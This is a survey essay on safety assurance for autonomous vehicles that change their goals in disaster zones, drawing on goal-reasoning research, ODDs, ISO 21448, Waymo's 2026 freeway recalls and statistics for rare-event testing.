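# Safety assurance for autonomous vehicles that change their goals in unanticipated situations

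## Survey vehicles in disasters and what it means to assure them

Most autonomous vehicles take a task from a person and work out how to do it. Some experimental ones can also drop a goal that has become impossible or dangerous, postpone it, or take up a new one that nobody assigned. Researchers call this process of deciding which goals to pursue "goal reasoning", and they have developed it largely for vehicles that work out of reach of their operators, such as underwater craft and robots sent into disaster areas. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system will not do unacceptable harm. Engineers normally begin by writing down what the system will do and where, but both are hard to specify for a vehicle that picks new goals in a wrecked town.

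*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018), an overview of research at the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes a simulation in which two autonomous vehicles respond to a disaster abroad. They must survey an airport and two office buildings, find a local official and set up communications for that person. A vehicle surveys a site by following waypoints back and forth, as one mows a lawn. A goal-reasoning program decides which site comes first and what to do when a survey falls behind. Aha's group left trials with real robots for later.

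Outside a simulator, the ground may move again after an earthquake. *Saving lives during Venezuela's twin earthquake catastrophe* (Goering, 2026) reports that two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, struck Venezuela 39 seconds apart on June 24, 2026, and that hundreds of aftershocks followed. A ground vehicle that crosses a cracked bridge on the way to the airport cannot count on using it on the way back. It cannot count on radio either. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which covers an exercise with small drones, reports that wireless links have repeatedly been badly degraded or missing after disasters.

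Survivors and rescuers stand where the vehicles need to go, and a vehicle can harm them without touching them. In La Guaira, the noise of crowds and motorbikes disturbed the search for people under the rubble, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelans Search for Survivors With the Only Help Available* (2026). A drone hovering over a collapsed building while rescuers listen for voices would add to the noise, and a rule against collisions would not prevent this.

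### Missions, goals and safety constraints

A mission is what the operator sent the vehicles to do (here, to survey the three sites, find the official, open a link and report). A goal is a state of affairs that a vehicle is currently trying to reach or maintain, such as having the whole airport surveyed or staying within radio range of the base. Vehicles may pursue many goals in turn to carry out one mission. Sifakis (2026) makes the same distinction in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* and adds that designers can add or modify goals without changing the mission.

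Sifakis then separates two kinds of goal. An invariant goal must hold all the time; his standard example is avoiding collisions. A transient goal has a target, such as a parked position or a battery charged to 80 percent, and the vehicle sets the goal aside once it reaches that target. A vehicle needs both kinds. Transient goals alone don't prevent harm, and a ground vehicle with only invariant goals could avoid collisions by never leaving the base, without surveying anything.

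Safety constraints are conditions that must hold whatever goal the vehicle is pursuing. They belong to what Sifakis calls invariant goals, which also include limits on resource use and keeping a positive bank balance. Calling safety a goal is risky because a goal-reasoning program is designed to reorder and drop goals. If "stay ten metres from people" and "survey the airport" are in the same list, ranked by priority number, a sufficiently urgent survey can outrank the safety constraint. Designers therefore have to put safety constraints where the goal-changing software cannot reorder or drop them.

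Even then, the constraints can conflict. Suppose the drone's battery falls to the level at which it must land, and people are standing on every flat surface below. Whatever goal it chooses, the drone cannot both land before the battery runs out and stay clear of people. Somebody has to rank these constraints beforehand, or make sure that the drone turns back early enough to avoid the conflict. The mission also conflicts with staying clear of people, because to find the official the drone must approach strangers closely enough to recognise one of them. The "stay clear" constraint therefore needs a specified distance and perhaps an exception.

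To plan at all, the vehicle needs a domain model, a description of possible states, actions and events and of their effects. Aha writes it as a tuple (S, A, E, γ). S is the set of states, for instance where each vehicle is, how much fuel it has and which roads are open. A is the set of actions the vehicles can take, such as driving to a waypoint. E holds the events that happen to them, such as an aftershock. The last item is a transition function,

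γ: S × (A ∪ E) → 2^S,

which takes a state together with an action or event and returns the set of states that could follow. It returns a set because driving down a damaged street may end at the far side or in a hole.

Aha does not assume that this model is complete or correct. An incomplete model might contain no event for a burst water main, and an incorrect one might list a fallen bridge as passable. A proof that the vehicle never enters a dangerous state in the model applies to the town only as far as the model matches the town.

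In safety engineering, a vehicle's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which engineers have designed it to operate and shown that it does so safely. For a survey drone, these might include daylight, wind below some limit, a satellite positioning signal and no crewed aircraft nearby. In a disaster, conditions can change so that a vehicle is outside its ODD even though nothing has happened to the vehicle itself. WNYC's *'If you are alive, make any noise'* (2026) reported that four days after the Venezuelan earthquakes, cargo planes began to land at the capital's main airport, which had partly reopened to relief flights. If a drone had been sent to survey the airport while it was closed and was out of radio contact when the runway opened, it would be flying outside its ODD and would receive no message about the change.

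A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the two survey vehicles, the main claim might be that they can survey these three sites, with intermittent radio, at a level of risk the relief authority accepts. Narrower claims would support it, covering how the vehicles keep clear of people and how they handle low batteries and lost links, and each claim would have its own tests or analyses.

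The term "stated use" is hard to apply to a vehicle that can change its own goals. A hundred safe surveys provide little evidence that a drone would be safe if it decided to hover over a crowd for an hour as a radio relay. The safety argument must therefore either cover every goal the vehicle could adopt or show that the safety constraints hold regardless of the goal. Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained".

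Sifakis puts the failure rate that safety-critical systems must meet at around 10⁻⁸ per hour, and holds that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee it. That is one failure in a hundred million hours, or more than eleven thousand years of continuous operation by a single vehicle. Nobody will collect that much experience of earthquakes, so test hours alone cannot show that a vehicle meets this rate. A survey drone may not have to meet the same figure as an airliner, because a two-kilogram aircraft over an empty runway can do much less damage, and a relief authority might reasonably accept more risk from it when lives depend on the survey.

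### When a vehicle has to choose its own goals

Letting a vehicle choose its own goals adds risk, so there should be a reason for it. One of the two conditions Aha gives is that the human operator is not always available. An operator who was always available could supply each new goal or steer the vehicle directly. Underwater vehicles are the clearest example, since they may be unable to communicate with anyone for weeks.

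The other condition is that nobody can supply a complete function

F: S → G

that gives, for every situation in S that the vehicle could meet, the goal in G that it ought to pursue. Given such a function, the vehicle would only have to look up the answer. If either condition fails, goal reasoning has little to do: the vehicle can ask the operator or consult F.

Twenty yes-or-no facts about the airport, the offices, the roads and the vehicles already make more than a million combinations, too many for a designer to go through one by one. The designer may still be able to define F, because a short rule can cover many situations at once. For example, adding "In any situation not on this list, return to base" turns a partial list into a complete function. That rule is good enough for some vehicles, so anyone who proposes goal reasoning should explain why it is inadequate.

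In the airport survey, it would bring both vehicles home at the first blocked road, with two sites unseen and the official not found. Going home can also be unsafe if the way back crosses the broken bridge. Designers cannot supply a function that gives the *right* goal in every situation, and how much they need one depends on how much is lost when a mission ends early.

An operator may also be only partly available. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that after Hurricanes Debby and Helene hit Florida in 2024, people in the field could reach the outside world through satellite and emergency phone networks, but analysts could use a drone's images only about a day after the news that it had collected them. An operator in that position can talk to the field team but can't see what the vehicle's camera recorded. They can order the vehicle home,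 but are poorly placed to decide whether the second office building is worth the risk.

Aha's table of simple and complex environments lists the two conditions alongside five more familiar properties. Goal-reasoning vehicles are meant for environments with some of the properties in the "complex" column. The last column of the table below applies each row to the airport survey.

| Property | Simple | Complex | The airport survey |
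|---|---|---|---|
| Operator availability | Constant | Intermittent or none | Radio comes and goes |
| Goal model (F) | Complete | Partial | No list covers every state of the town |
| Accessibility | Full | Partial | Cameras cannot see inside the offices |
| Updates | Static | Dynamic | Aftershocks, crowds, a runway that reopens |
| Action effects | Discrete | Continuous | Position and battery charge vary smoothly |
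| Action outcomes | Deterministic | Stochastic | A street may or may not bear the vehicle |
| Agents | Single | Multiple | Two vehicles, rescuers, residents, aircraft |

The "accessibility" row is also a problem for F. F takes the true situation as its input, but a vehicle with partial sensing has only a belief about the situation. If that belief is wrong, the vehicle can choose the wrong goal even if F gives the right goal for every situation.

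### What vehicles do in disasters now

People have steered most of the robots used in disasters. After the 2011 Tohoku earthquake and tsunami in Japan, remotely operated underwater vehicles recovered bodies from flooded areas. *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics* recounts that operators also sent ground and air robots into parts of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant that were too dangerous for people. In *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels*, Bush and Wang (2017) imagined air and ground scouts, much like Aha's pair, surveying damaged roads and bridges for a relief convoy after an earthquake. They observed that uncrewed systems were then typically teleoperated, meaning that a person drove them from a distance.

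Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University, one of the founders of rescue robotics, told Donaldson in *Professor Robin Murphy* that her group first assumed its robots would all be autonomous, but learned from fieldwork that robot and operator had to cooperate. She said disasters differ too much for anyone even to simulate the range of situations that arise. She would have the robot handle the tedious details of movement while the operator stops, looks and works out what is going on. Her rule for bringing machines to a disaster is that "you must not make things worse", and she normally considers it unethical to bring an untried robot.

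From 2018 to 2021 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Subterranean Challenge to test how well robots could explore underground with less human help. Teams sent groups of walking, rolling and flying robots into mine tunnels, the lower levels of an unfinished nuclear plant and finally a course inside a Kentucky cavern. The robots scored points by locating objects that stood in for survivors, such as backpacks, phones and mannequins. Only one person per team could command them, and rock blocked radio contact for long stretches. The top two teams in the 2021 final each scored 23 out of 40. So the robots could explore unknown ground on their own and find many of the objects. But their goal never changed during a run, and no living person was in their way.

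Small aerial drones are now routine in disaster response. Manzini and colleagues count at least 16 disasters where emergency agencies and others had flown them by 2025. In Florida, the agencies in charge of the response decided where the drones flew, and AI analyzed the images afterwards. After Hurricanes Debby and Helene, a model graded the damage to 415 buildings in 18 minutes of computing time, and people inspected every result before emergency managers received it, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025).

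The May 2026 exercise, which trained 23 drone teams in Florida and Missouri, gave a good reason for that inspection. The image-reading system did well on buildings but overestimated the damage to roads. It marked 35.3 percent of the total road length as damaged, when the true figure was about 5 percent, and on one site it labelled nearly 80 percent of the road length a total loss. Shadows, dark tar, trees and maps misaligned with the photographs all caused errors. Manzini and colleagues concluded that the road component was not ready for operational use.

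In Florida, that error takes up some of a data manager's time, but it would do more damage in a vehicle that chooses its own goals. A ground vehicle that trusted those labels would treat about a third of the road network as closed. It might abandon the airport as unreachable even though the road was open, and with the radio down, nobody could correct it.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University spent three days around the start of July 2026 searching collapsed buildings in La Guaira, Venezuela, with snake robots, which are thin, jointed machines with a camera at the front. A team member drove the robot remotely while rescuers watched the pictures. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* reports equipment failures and changing conditions. The team found no survivors, but ruling out a site let crews move on to the next. People decided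 when to give up on a site based on the camera pictures, a decision that a goal-reasoning vehicle would make itself.

Commercial UAV News reported that foreign companies also brought drones and qualified pilots to Venezuela. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli drone tech helping Mexican rescuers in Venezuela* credits one firm's drones with helping to save a man who had spent more than 72 hours under rubble.

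Ground robots remain rare partly because they are expensive. Murphy wrote on Robohub that they typically cost $50,000 to $150,000, while a drone can cost as little as $1,000, and that the building collapses where ground robots are used seldom happen. However, robot dogs at a national competition in Guangzhou in October 2026 located trapped people through thick smoke and worked inside a container heated to around 140 degrees Celsius, according to People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026). *FDNY Explores Convergence of Robotics for Public Safety Operations* (McNabb, 2026) reports that New York's fire department, one of the world's largest, was still exploring how to use drones and ground robots together in March 2026. The mixed team that Aha's relief scenarios call for is therefore still new to the department.

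China Daily's *Unmanned emergency solutions save lives* (2026) describes how robotic boats took the place of rescuers in dangerous currents and drones restored mobile phone coverage during the July 2026 floods in Guangxi, in southern China. Restoring communications is also one of the jobs of Aha's vehicles. The underwater goal-reasoning work that Aha reports concerns naval surveys more than rescue. As an example of the risk of losing contact, he notes in a footnote that four of the US Navy's autonomous underwater vehicles, together worth a million dollars, went missing during a training exercise in 2010 and were found only after an intense search.

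Robotaxis carry paying passengers through city traffic with nobody at the wheel, but very little of their safety record could support a safety case for the airport survey, because it comes from mapped streets with help on call. Robotaxi operators choose the ODD in advance. They map the streets, decide which districts and what weather to serve, and keep remote staff to advise a car that cannot interpret a scene. The passenger supplies the destination, and when all else fails the car can usually pull over and wait, although robotaxis have also met situations their designers did not foresee. An earthquake removes most of these supports at once. The map is out of date, the remote staff may be unreachable, and a stopped vehicle may be blocking the only road an ambulance can use.

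## What makes a situation unanticipated

An unanticipated situation is one for which the designers specified no response, regardless of how rare or dramatic it is. A designer may have a rule for a once-in-a-century flood but none for a badly parked bus. For the airport survey, it helps to distinguish four cases, because tests reveal a lot about some of them and very little about others.

In a foreseen variation, the details are new, but the designers have already planned for that kind of situation. For example, they expect blocked streets, so they give the ground vehicle a rule to mark a blocked street as closed and plan another route. The rule applies even if the vehicle has never encountered the particular heap of bricks blocking the street.

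A foreseen condition outside the ODD is one that the designers considered and ruled out. For example, they know that a drone can't fly safely in strong wind, so they set a limit and specify that the drone lands or turns back when the wind exceeds it. Designers sometimes forget to specify a response, and the situation is then unanticipated even though they foresaw the condition. They might list "crewed aircraft nearby" as outside the ODD but give no instruction for a drone that is already over the runway when a cargo plane approaches.

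A situation can also be unanticipated because nobody foresaw a particular combination of things, even though the domain model can describe each of them. Suppose an aftershock brings down the bridge behind the ground vehicle. One rule requires the vehicle to stay where it is until an operator decides what it should do. A rescue truck then arrives, and a second rule requires the vehicle to clear the road for emergency vehicles. The only clear ground is the approach to the broken bridge, which a third rule forbids it to enter. Each rule is sensible on its own, but nobody considered what should happen when all three apply at once.

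Finally, the vehicle may meet something its model has no terms for. For example, rescuers listening for voices under the rubble may call for silence. A drone whose domain model contains positions, batteries, roads and people, but no sounds, cannot represent that call. It would detect several people standing still beside a collapsed building and might treat the site as a good one to survey next.

Whether something counts as a combination or as a missing term depends on which attributes the designers listed. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) defines a situation as a set of values for the attributes in the ODD. Its example, an uncrewed ship, has three attributes: the density of one type of vessel (none, low or high), the density of a second type, and the shortest time to a collision (short or long). That makes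 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations, few enough for an engineer to check one by one. None of them covers a drifting container, which is neither type of vessel, so the software would have to count it as a vessel or leave it out.

The same work includes a program, SAVE, that adapts the ship's controller when the probabilities of passing from one situation to another differ from those assumed in the design. Vázquez and colleagues tested it in simulation on 20 variants with randomly changed probabilities. SAVE found a controller that met the requirements in 14 of them, while the unadapted controller failed in all 20. The researchers describe the variants as unforeseen situations outside the ODD, but the attributes and possible failures were still the ones already listed. The requirements were also loose, since the probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations only had to stay below 95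 percent. The result is encouraging for variations and combinations, but it has no bearing on the drifting container.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is a standard for road vehicles on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken but the vehicle's functions, working as designed, are not good enough for the situation. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, explain that engineers using the standard classify scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. This gives four areas: known and safe (area 1), known and unsafe (area 2), unknown and unsafe (area 3), and unknown and safe (area 4).

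Engineers treat the two unsafe areas differently. In area 2, they verify that the vehicle handles the known hazards and look for the boundary at which its behaviour goes from failing to safe. In area 3, they validate the vehicle by using simulation and randomised scenarios to look for hazards that nobody has listed. They hope to find triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a gap between what the vehicle does and what it should do.

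"Unknown" in this scheme covers both unforeseen combinations and missing terms, which are very different problems for a tester. A simulator can produce new combinations by rearranging what it already contains, but it cannot supply missing terms this way. For example, a simulator without sound cannot produce a call for silence. The standard's second axis also separates harmful gaps from harmless ones, which the four cases do not. Many of the things missing from a domain model are harmless, so a designer with limited time should look first for those that aren't.

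A single incident report can also move a scenario from unknown and unsafe to known and unsafe, but the risk does not fall until a repair works.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, spent much of 2026 fixing how its cars handle freeway construction zones. On April 11 and 19, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure and into active roadworks. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo said that in the Bay Area events the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

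Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles, which meant updating their software. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Cars began to return to freeways on June 25.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software again on November 6. Three days later, three cars drove into coned-off lanes on Highway 101. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove on the shoulder before police blocked it.

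California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the first problem and said it had led to no collisions or injuries. The second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily obstructed.

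The Phoenix events involved a foreseen condition outside the ODD, assuming (as seems safe) that Waymo never meant its cars to drive through active roadworks. Any developer of a car for freeways would anticipate construction, and the right response was to stay out. The software failed to recognise that the condition had arisen.

The May incidents are harder to classify. Any car that failed to detect the construction zone repeated the Phoenix failure. Any car that detected the zone but entered it to avoid another hazard met an unforeseen combination of circumstances, in which two reasonable rules applied and the car followed the wrong one. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of cars, out of the seven, for each cause.

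By October, everyone knew that closed lanes were a hazard, so the autumn events belong in the known and unsafe area even if a new arrangement of cones and traffic triggered them. The state regulator took much the same view. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the regulator's spokesperson points out that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions for the May ones.

The highway patrol's traffic break looks like an unforeseen combination. Waymo's software presumably has terms for police cars, slow traffic and shoulders, but it failed to treat police cars driving slowly across the lanes as an order to stay behind them. If the software has no way to represent such an order, this was a missing term instead. It is unclear from the public accounts which it was. The case of the obstructed officer is more clearly a combination, because the car could follow the hand signal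 but something then blocked its view.

An earlier recall shows that designers can foresee a condition without giving the vehicle an adequate response to it. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on April 20 an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The designers had foreseen flooding well enough to build a detector for it. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. Leaving the freeways in November also narrowed the ODD. A taxi company can stay in business under such restrictions, but a relief team cannot carry out its mission if it keeps its vehicles out of damaged districts.

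None of these events clearly involved a missing term. At least 24 were entries into closed lanes, a familiar problem that kept recurring. On mapped streets with staff on call, then, the 2026 events seem to have resulted more from poor recognition and incomplete repairs than from novel situations.

### What a clean test record proves

The argument that testing cannot assure safety for unforeseen combinations and missing terms has three premises. First, test results hold only for the distribution of situations that the tests sampled. Second, a disaster changes that distribution. Third, rare situations together carry much of the risk, even though each is unlikely, so nobody can dismiss the ones that the tests missed.

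Even with the fairest possible sample, a short test record proves little. Suppose the two survey vehicles complete 20 exercises without a failure. If each mission fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

Vehicles that fail one exercise in seven would still pass all 20 about one time in twenty. At 95 percent confidence, the clean record rules out only failure rates above about 14 percent. To show at the same confidence that the rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000, the team needs 2,995 exercises without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.05. At ten exercises a week, that takes almost six years. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 exercises.

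These figures assume that p is the same for every mission, that missions fail independently, that somebody notices every failure and that the vehicle stays the same throughout. A software update breaks the last assumption, since the earlier runs tested a different vehicle. Missions can also fail to be independent. Waymo's seven cars on May 18 ran the same software and met active roadworks in the same area, so they count for much less than seven separate trials. Similarly, one aftershock can put both earthquake survey vehicles in trouble at once.

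Disasters change the distribution of situations that autonomous vehicles meet. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes power cuts, floods and earthquakes as inevitable events outside the vehicles' experience, and a power cut in San Francisco stalled hundreds of robotaxis. Testers can correct for part of the change. If blocked roads are ten times as common after an earthquake as on the exercise ground, testers can give exercises with blocked roads more weight when they estimate the failure rate, but they can't do this for situations that never came up in an exercise.

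### A heavy tail of surprises

The premise about rare situations comes mostly from Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving-car safety for about 30 years. Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix what they find. The first world has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, so the developers meet every type about ten times and, with luck, fix them all.

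In the second world there are 100,000 types, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing turns up about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of different types, and so covers about 1 percent of the types. If the developers fix every one, the average distance between surprises rises from 1,000,000 miles to about 1,010,000. A distribution like this, with many rare types that together matter, has a heavy tail. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by testing on the road and fixing each failure.

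The 2018 slides have a question mark after the heading about a heavy-tailed real world. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman is more confident that the real world is heavy-tailed, partly because ordinary things combine in more ways than anyone can collect. For example, a driver can stop and then go at a stop sign on a fixed pole with a pedestrian's hand resting on it, but if a construction worker is holding the same sign on a loose pole, the driver must wait until the worker turns it round. A vehicle trained on signs, poles and people separately could still get this wrong.

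A team can check from its own records which of the two worlds it more nearly inhabits. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next encounter will be of a type not yet seen as

N₁ / N,

where N is the number of encounters logged and N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once. If 30 of 200 logged encounters were of types seen only once, the estimate is 30/200, or 15 percent. To see why, remove each encounter from the log in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 199. For exactly 30 of the 200 it does not, so those 30 would have been new had they come last.

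After a billion miles in Koopman's worlds, the estimate is close to zero in the world with 100 types of surprise, because almost every type has turned up several times. In the world with 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of a type seen only once, so the estimate is 99 percent. Both worlds had the same overall rate of surprises at the start of testing, so counting failures alone would not have distinguished them.

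The estimate assumes that the next encounter comes from the same source as the logged ones and that their order carries no information. A log from exercises therefore predicts how often the next exercise will bring a new type of encounter. The first hour after an earthquake is a different source, and the true figure there could be far above 15 percent. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the log. One person may count "road blocked by a bus" and "road blocked by a tree" as two types and another may count them as one. Finer sorting produces more types seen only once, which raises the estimate. If the vehicle sorts its own encounters, it will put things its model has no terms for under the nearest existing label, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also does not measure danger, since a new type of encounter may be harmless.

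Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, considered one of several answers to the heavy tail, which is to watch the fleet closely, report every near miss, and fix the cause before a similar situation leads to a loss. They added that anyone who argues this way must deal with edge cases that arrive together. An earthquake creates many of them within an hour, before anyone has read the first report, and if the radio is down, the reports may not arrive.

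Another answer is to keep remote assistants on call, as robotaxi companies do. Koopman thinks robotaxis aren't currently viable for general use without them, and says the car must recognise that it needs help, which is difficult because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant must then understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve it, and avoid mistakes that the car cannot catch. A survey vehicle out of radio range cannot get this help even if it recognises that it needs it.

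Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that a formula with only one or two parameters describes the random variation in both human and automated driving, including its rare extremes. This should help simulators reproduce rare driving behaviour at realistic rates. The formula covers extreme versions of known behaviour, which are foreseen variations, but it can't be extended to kinds of event that nobody has recorded.

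### Generating edge cases

Testers can search for rare situations rather than wait for them to turn up. Random tests based on normal operation may consist almost entirely of safe cases from which testers learn nothing. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* illustrates this with one car following another. At most distances and speeds nothing dramatic happens, and sudden braking causes a crash only near the edge of safe operation, so it makes sense to concentrate the tests there.

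Researchers define edge cases differently. Hodge and colleagues mean statistical outliers that a vehicle rarely encounters and that lie on the boundary of its ODD. Koopman means anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. A search for only rare events would have missed a problem his team once found in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

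Hodge and colleagues generate edge cases with language models small enough to run on a laptop. One model receives the safety requirements and descriptions of the vehicle and its surroundings, and generates a scenario. A second model critiques the scenario so that the first can refine it, and a simulator runs the result and measures the vehicle's performance. The program then generates either more scenarios like those the vehicle handled poorly or different ones. Finally, it groups the scenarios by their scores and descriptions to find which conditions expose a gap. In simulation, this method produced more edge cases and uncovered more hazards than the baseline methods.

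For the airport survey, a tool like this could find the trap at the broken bridge, since every part of the trap is already in the domain model. It would help less with terms missing from the model. A language model's training data includes text about earthquakes, so it might well suggest that rescuers call for silence. But the program encodes its scenarios as spatial layouts for a simulator, and a layout can't represent a call for silence. The suggestion would still be useful if a designer read it and added noise to the domain model.

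Generated scenarios also can't show, as random tests can, how often the vehicle will fail on its missions. If it fails in 40 of 100 scenes that a program chose for their difficulty, nobody can estimate its failure rate on missions without knowing how often such scenes occur.

### Anticipating effects instead of causes

The main reply to these arguments is that a designer can anticipate effects without anticipating their causes. Wheels can lose traction on mud, ice, spilled oil or loose brick, but the vehicle needs only one response to lost traction, and the same is true of lost radio contact. This reply is particularly strong against the heavy-tail argument. If Koopman's 100,000 types of surprise produced only 20 effects, equally often, each effect would occur about 50 times in a billion miles, and the developers could test the response to every one.

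However, responses to effects can interfere with each other. Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, describes an off-road vehicle that is climbing a slope when an obstacle comes into view. Its collision avoidance slows it down, and it loses traction, starts to slide and may roll over. Wolf notes that expert drivers sometimes accept the collision and bring the vehicle to a safe state later, where the terrain allows. The designers had anticipated the obstacle and may have anticipated lost traction, but their response to the obstacle caused the loss of traction. Twenty effects make 190 pairs, still far fewer than 100,000 causes, so a team could reasonably test every pair in simulation.

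Sometimes the right response also depends on the cause. If the drone loses radio contact because it has flown behind an office building, it should go back the way it came. If the base station has lost power, going back won't restore contact, and it may be better for the drone to finish the survey and bring the pictures home. A ground vehicle whose wheels slip on mud can stop while it plans its next move, but stopping may be the worst choice if the wheels are slipping because the slab beneath it is tilting.

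The reply works best where the vehicle can sense the effect on itself and one response is safe for nearly every cause. For example, if a battery drains faster than planned, turning back early is sensible whether the reason is cold, headwind or an ageing cell. The reply works worst where the effect falls on somebody else. If a drone drowns out a voice under the rubble, none of its own readings, such as traction, radio contact or charge, would look wrong. Designers can add effects on other people to the list, such as noise or a downdraught that shifts loose debris, but somebody has to think of each one first.

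## How a vehicle changes its goals during a mission

A vehicle does not always need a new goal when something unexpected happens. If the ground vehicle reaches the airport ten minutes late, it may only need to correct its estimate of its speed. *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, 2014) lists four responses: adjusting the vehicle's expectations or its model of the world, repairing the current plan, making a new plan for the same goal, or changing the goal.

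One example is an underwater vehicle or small aircraft that travels from point x to point y through a current or wind. A corridor around the expected path is a soft bound, which the vehicle should stay within if it can. A larger box around the corridor is a hard bound, which it must not leave. The actual current or wind differs from the forecast and pushes the vehicle out of the corridor and eventually out of the box.

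The program could adjust its expectations by widening the corridor to match how much the path has varied, so that it ignores later deviations of the same size. It could repair the plan by allowing more time or switching to a steering method suited to a stronger current. If it found an obstacle on the route, it would plan again from scratch. It could also postpone the trip until conditions improve, or abandon y for another goal.

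Widening the corridor takes the least work, but it can hide a real problem. If the current is getting stronger, each adjustment makes the next deviation look normal until the vehicle reaches the edge of the box. The program should therefore be able to widen only soft bounds. A rule to stay ten metres from people is a hard bound, and the program should not loosen it however often the vehicle has flown closer.

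The program also has to act before the vehicle crosses a hard bound. *R-HTN* (2026), which concerns planning under safety rules, distinguishes a vehicle that is already in a forbidden zone from one whose next n actions would take it there. If the vehicle has not yet entered the zone, the program can look for a repaired plan that avoids it and still reaches the user's goal. Suppose a current carries the vehicle towards the edge of the box at 0.5 metres per second. If the program needs 20 seconds to find a new plan and the vehicle then needs 25 seconds to stop drifting, the program must start planning when the vehicle is at least 0.5 × (20 + 25) = 22.5 metres from the edge.

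Sometimes a vehicle has to change its goal because no new plan for the old one is good enough. Roberts and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that is measuring the sea's salinity when a ship approaches. A motion planner would avoid the ship and continue measuring, but depending on the mission and the ship, the vehicle may instead need to contact the ship, hide from it, or go home and report it.

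Michael Cox of the Wright State Research Institute has a compact way to write a change of goal, which Aha adopts:

β(s, g) → g′.

The function β takes the current state s and goal g and returns a goal g′. If the vehicle only adjusts its expectations, repairs its plan or plans again, g′ is the same as g.

The function F from the airport survey's table of conditions took only the situation as its input. β also takes the current goal, because the same event can matter for one goal and not for another. For example, if the bridge to the airport falls while the ground vehicle is on its way there, the vehicle could sensibly survey an office on the near bank instead. If it is already on the near bank and heading home, it should keep its goal. F could make this distinction only if the designer had included the current goal in the description of the situation.

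Cox also breaks β down into a sequence of simpler changes, such as deleting a goal, adding a subgoal or doing nothing. Designers could restrict which of these changes a vehicle may make. For example, they might let it delete or postpone a survey but not add a site that nobody assigned.

### Goal-driven autonomy

Goal-driven autonomy, which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha introduced in 2010, is a four-step method for computing the new goal g′. It works alongside an ordinary planner, which takes the state, the goal and the domain model. The planner returns a plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ and a list of expectations ⟨χ₁, …, χₙ⟩, where χᵢ describes the states that should follow action aᵢ.

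Suppose the ground vehicle's plan is to drive to the bridge, cross it and start the airport survey. According to χ₂, the vehicle should be on the far bank after the second action.

**Discrepancy detection.** After each action, the program compares what the vehicle observes with what the planner predicted, and any difference is called a discrepancy. Here, the vehicle is still on the near bank and its camera shows no road ahead.

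**Explanation.** The program then looks for a cause. An aftershock may have brought down the bridge, or the vehicle may have taken a wrong turn and reached the riverbank fifty metres upstream. The cause affects what to do next, since relief trucks need a warning only if the bridge has fallen. DiscoverHistory, a program from Aha's group, searches for a history of events that would explain the observations.

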